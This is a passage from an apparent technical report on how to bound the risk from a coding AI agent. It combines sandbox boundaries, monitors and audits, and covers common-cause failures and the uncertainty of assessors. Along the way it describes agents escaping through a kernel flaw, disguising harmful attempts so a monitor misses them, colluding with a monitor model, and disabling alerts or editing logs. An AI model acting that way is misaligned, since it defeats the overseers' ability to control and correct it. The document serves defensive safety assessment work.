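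A container that shares the host's Linux kernel is unlikely to be perfect. The kernel is hundreds of times larger than the Sizewell software, which nobody would call fault-free, and in July 2026 agents at OpenAI escaped through one of the kernel's flaws. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure found during assessment invalidates a claim of perfection, and that engineers must then replace the whole channel.

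A small egress proxy is more promising if it is the machine's only outside connection. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for thoroughly verified software, and they use 1 in 100 in their example because there is little experience in estimating such numbers. But they define perfection as the absence of critical failures, which a proof of correctness doesn't guarantee if the specification is wrong. Cowork's first proxy enforced its list exactly and still let an attacker take files, so it was imperfect by their definition. For the coding agent, pB has to include the chance of a bad list as well as a bug.

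Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a complex system that does all the work while a simple checker watches for dangerous behaviour. They show that the rate of undetected failures is at most the complex system's failure rate times the probability that the checker is imperfect. In the coding example, the agent would be the complex system and the boundary would be the checker. If the agent attempts a forbidden harm in one job in 100, and the boundary has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the agent succeeds in at most one job in 10,000 on average.

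That average combines two very different cases. There is a 99% chance that the boundary stops every forbidden attempt, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw that could let as many as one job in 100 do harm. An operator who runs 10,000 jobs should therefore expect either none of them or perhaps as many as 100 to do harm.

### An agent that adapts to the flaw

The fourth step of the proof fails if the agent can look for flaws in the boundary and change its behaviour when it finds one. The following extension to such an agent is this report's, not Littlewood and Rushby's.

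Suppose there is a 1% chance that the boundary has a gap. If there is no gap, the agent makes crude attempts, and the monitor misses 10% of them. If there is a gap, the agent finds it and makes the attempt look like ordinary work, and the monitor misses 60%. The monitor's overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.105, so the bound would be 0.105 × 0.01, or about 0.001. The true probability that both layers fail is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, nearly six times as high. The bound is too low because a gap changes what the agent tries, which makes the monitor more likely to miss it.

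Even an agent that isn't hostile will end up using the gap if it keeps trying routes until one works, and the monitor's developers probably didn't include that route in their tests.

A weaker bound holds under any kind of adaptation. In *SAGE*, a proposal for layered safeguards on generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) points out that several detectors can't all miss an event more often than the best of them misses it. The same is true of a boundary and a monitor, because every joint failure is also a failure of each layer. In the example, the probability of joint failure is therefore at most 0.01, but this is no lower than the bound for the boundary alone.

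To claim more, she needs the monitor's miss rate against an agent that already knows about a gap. She could plant a gap, tell her testers where it is, and let them practise against the monitor. If they get past the monitor 60% of the time, she can use 0.6 for m1, as long as the real agent is no better at evasion than they are.

An agent can also use a gap repeatedly until somebody closes it. If the monitor has an independent 50% chance of missing each attempt, an agent that uses the gap ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first alarm stops the agent before the flagged action takes effect, that chance falls to 50%, because the agent succeeds only if the monitor misses the first attempt. The value of m1 therefore depends partly on what the operator does after an alarm.

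### Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

The bound's last condition, that the assessor knows pA and pB, never holds in practice. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish the uncertainty of a coin toss from uncertainty about whether the coin is fair, and their proof deals with the first kind. The second kind can make pA and pB depend on each other again, because evidence about one layer may change what an assessor believes about the other. If one team built both layers and the monitor does badly in tests, the operator may start to doubt that the team understood what the boundary was supposed to forbid.

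Suppose she thinks the team is equally likely to have been careful or careless:

| The team was | Chance that the boundary is imperfect | Monitor's miss rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Careless | 0.019 | 0.18 | 0.00342 |
| Average | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.00172 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.001, but the average of the two products is 0.00172. The first figure is too low because a bad boundary and a bad monitor tend to come from the same team.

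Few people could describe all such links in their own beliefs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore ask an assessor only about each channel separately and then assume the worst possible link. They also replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor protection system that has to act twice a year for 50 years, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would give 99% confidence of no failures. If ε is the highest failure rate that counts as quasi-perfect, and pB is now the probability that B is worse than that, the chance of system failure is at most

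ε·(1 − pB) + pA·pB.

Assuming the worst link between doubts about the two channels can greatly weaken the guarantee. In one example, ε is 1 in 10 million. The assessor is 95% confident that channel A fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that channel B has less than a 1% chance of falling short of quasi-perfection. If both claims were certain, the formula would give about 2 in 10 million. But Zhao and colleagues can guarantee only that the average failure probability is no more than about 0.05, because the assessor's two 5% doubts might be about the same circumstances, in which A might always fail and B might certainly be flawed.

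The guaranteed average drops to about 5 in a million if the assessor is also certain that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that B has no more than a 10% chance of falling short. For the coding agent, a generous but certain upper limit on the chance of a gap may therefore be more useful than a precise estimate that the operator only half believes.

The operator can also state a confidence level instead of an average. Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If she is 90% confident that the chance of a gap is below 0.01, and 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than half of the attempts that get through, she can be at least 85% confident that the product of the two probabilities is below 0.005. This holds whether or not her doubts are independent.

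Tests without a failure only slowly reduce the doubt about a possibly perfect channel. In another of Zhao and colleagues' illustrations, the upper bound on the chance that B isn't quasi-perfect starts at about 10%. It drops to 4.7% after 1,000 demands without a failure, but only to 2.5% after 100,000, because a channel that is just short of quasi-perfect may fail too rarely for such tests to expose it.

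Some safety cases avoid this work by arguing that each channel's estimate is so cautious that the product must be cautious too. Zhao and colleagues object that nobody knows how to tell whether the caution in the estimates outweighs the dependence between the failures. They concede that their own method still requires difficult judgements that some assessors won't be able to make. They think the honest course for those assessors is to refuse to give a number.

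### Causes that defeat both layers

Assessors can deal with much of this dependence by giving shared causes a probability of their own. Let q be the probability that some common cause defeats both layers, and let q1 and q2 be their failure probabilities when no such cause is present. If the layers then fail independently, the probability that both fail is at most

q + (1 − q)·q1·q2.

The first term assumes that a common cause always defeats both layers. With q = 0.001 and q1 = q2 = 0.01, the result is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the layers failed independently. Dividing both q1 and q2 by ten would reduce the result only to about 0.0010, whereas halving q would reduce it to about 0.0006.

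Eslamimehr proves the same formula for any number of detectors and concludes that adding detectors can't establish a joint miss probability below q. If the operator's target is 0.0005 and q is 0.001, she has to find and remove shared causes.

Even a weak correlation between the layers' failures can have this effect. Eslamimehr also gives an exact formula for the two-layer case. If each layer fails 1% of the time and the correlation between their failures is 0.1, both fail together about 0.11% of the time, almost the same elevenfold increase.

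Littlewood and Rushby put q at 1 in 100,000 in their worked example. If A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's failure probability is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from shared causes. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends never claiming a common-cause failure probability below 1 in 100,000, whatever the evidence. A team running a coding agent on ordinary cloud machines would need exceptionally strong evidence to claim a probability that low.

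Several causes could defeat both isolation and monitoring:

| Shared cause | How the boundary fails | How the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains administrator rights on a machine that runs both, or steals a password that controls both | It lifts the limits | It turns off the alerts or edits the logs |
| Traffic finds a route around the egress proxy | Nothing checks the destination | A monitor that reads the proxy's log never receives the request |
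| The staff misunderstand the test environment | They leave a connection to the internet open | They tell the monitor that the agent can reach only simulated targets |
| The operator switches to a much more capable model | It finds flaws that the old model missed | It hides harm better than the examples in the monitor's tests |

Trust in one layer can also weaken the other. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running in the sandboxed evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. When staff leave a monitor off because they trust the sandbox, the chance that both layers fail equals the chance that the sandbox fails.

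Shared logic can defeat a working alarm, as an aircraft incident showed in February 2005. Engines flamed out on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The control computer in charge of the pumps could not get its commands to them. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby call this essentially a common-cause failure. An operator would make the same mistake by having staff ignore the monitor's alarms whenever the sandbox reported no problems.

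The common-cause formula suits an operator who has tested each layer separately. If she has instead measured m1 on real boundary failures of every kind, m1 already includes the cases in which one cause defeated both layers, so adding q would count them twice.

### How much two safeguards have in common

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how often methods for aligning AI models would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case ten safeguards are no safer than one.

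They then compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Training on people's ratings, training on another model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model all share five of the seven conditions, including a sudden jump in capability and a model that pretends to be aligned. Having models debate before a human judge combines much better with altering a model's internal representations. These two methods share only one weakness, which is that a model may carry its training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

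Dung and Mai base these verdicts on argument, not experiment, and call them exploratory. Their analysis leaves out monitoring, but applying their list to the coding agent suggests that a boundary and a monitor share fewer ways of failing than two monitors built from similar models. A monitor model might collude with the agent or believe its false explanation, but a file-access rule can do neither. A jump in capability could weaken both the monitor and the boundary. The operator would probably gain more from adding a simple boundary to a monitor than from adding a second monitor of the same kind, if she keeps the two layers' machines, passwords and data sources separate.

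### Barriers multiply, doubts add

Failure probabilities can multiply only when either safeguard could stop the harm by itself. The premises of a safety case are different, because the argument needs every one of them. The claim that the coding agent's boundary holds might rest on four:

- the runtime applies the rules before the agent's first command;
- no network route avoids the proxy;
- nobody has mounted the home folder;
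- the agent can't exploit any flaw in the kernel.

If the operator is 95% confident in each of the four premises, her confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%, because her doubts could add up to 20%. If the premises are independent, the figure is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If all the doubts arise in the same circumstances, it is 95%. Overlap therefore makes a set of premises more likely to be true together, although it makes a set of barriers less safe.

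A 20% doubt is much larger than the 1% chance of a gap in the earlier examples. To guarantee 99% confidence that all four premises hold, the operator would need 99.75% confidence in each. A false premise doesn't always produce a gap, since the agent may never find a kernel flaw, for example, but it removes the operator's grounds for ruling out a gap.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. They expect that to be very hard for judgements about the future, and harder still for a complete safety case. They add that the result might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, because the arguments would then act more like barriers,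 and the conclusion could still hold if one failed.

Barrett and colleagues also note that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Suppose the operator can be 80% confident that her monitor misses at most 10% of harmful actions, or 95% confident that it misses at most 20%. If she assumes that it misses every harmful action when the claim is false, the stronger claim gives an average miss rate of up to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. The weaker claim gives a better guarantee, with an average miss rate of up to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24.

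False alarms add up too, because either layer can stop harmless work. If the boundary blocks 5% of harmless jobs and the monitor stops 5% of the rest, the agent fails to finish nearly 10% of all harmless jobs.

In some systems an unnecessary stop is itself dangerous. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank, because a monitor had treated correct readings of very fast rolling as faulty data and triggered a reset. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as designed, but that implausible data was a poor sign of the equipment fault it was meant to detect. Pausing a coding agent halfway through an update to a live database could do similar damage.

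### Why an audit after the harm is not a barrier

Adding a next-day audit to a boundary and a monitor doesn't lower the chance of harm from a leak of customer records, because finding the leak the next day doesn't undo it. The chance is still the 0.0145 from the first formula. If the auditors overlook 20% of harmful actions, multiplying by 0.2 to get 0.0029 would understate the risk.

If nobody can release the agent's code before an auditor approves it, the audit can prevent harm from the rewritten login check. The calculation should then include the auditor's miss rate on changes the monitor has already passed, since an auditor who relies on the monitor's verdict will tend to repeat its mistakes.

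The monitor has to meet the same standard. Suppose it detects 90% of leaks in comments but flags a third of those only after the comment is public. It then prevents 60% of the leaks, so m2 is 0.4 rather than 0.1. If m2 were 0.4 for all permitted harm, the total in the first example would rise from 0.0145 to 0.0445.

Audits can still prevent later harm. If auditors have an independent 10% chance of finding each harmful action, and the operator stops the agent as soon as they find one, the agent will on average have done harm ten times before it is stopped. With a 50% chance the average is two, and with a perfect audit it is one. No audit can prevent the first harm, so if that harm is irreversible, the operator has to make it unlikely enough with the boundary and the monitor alone.
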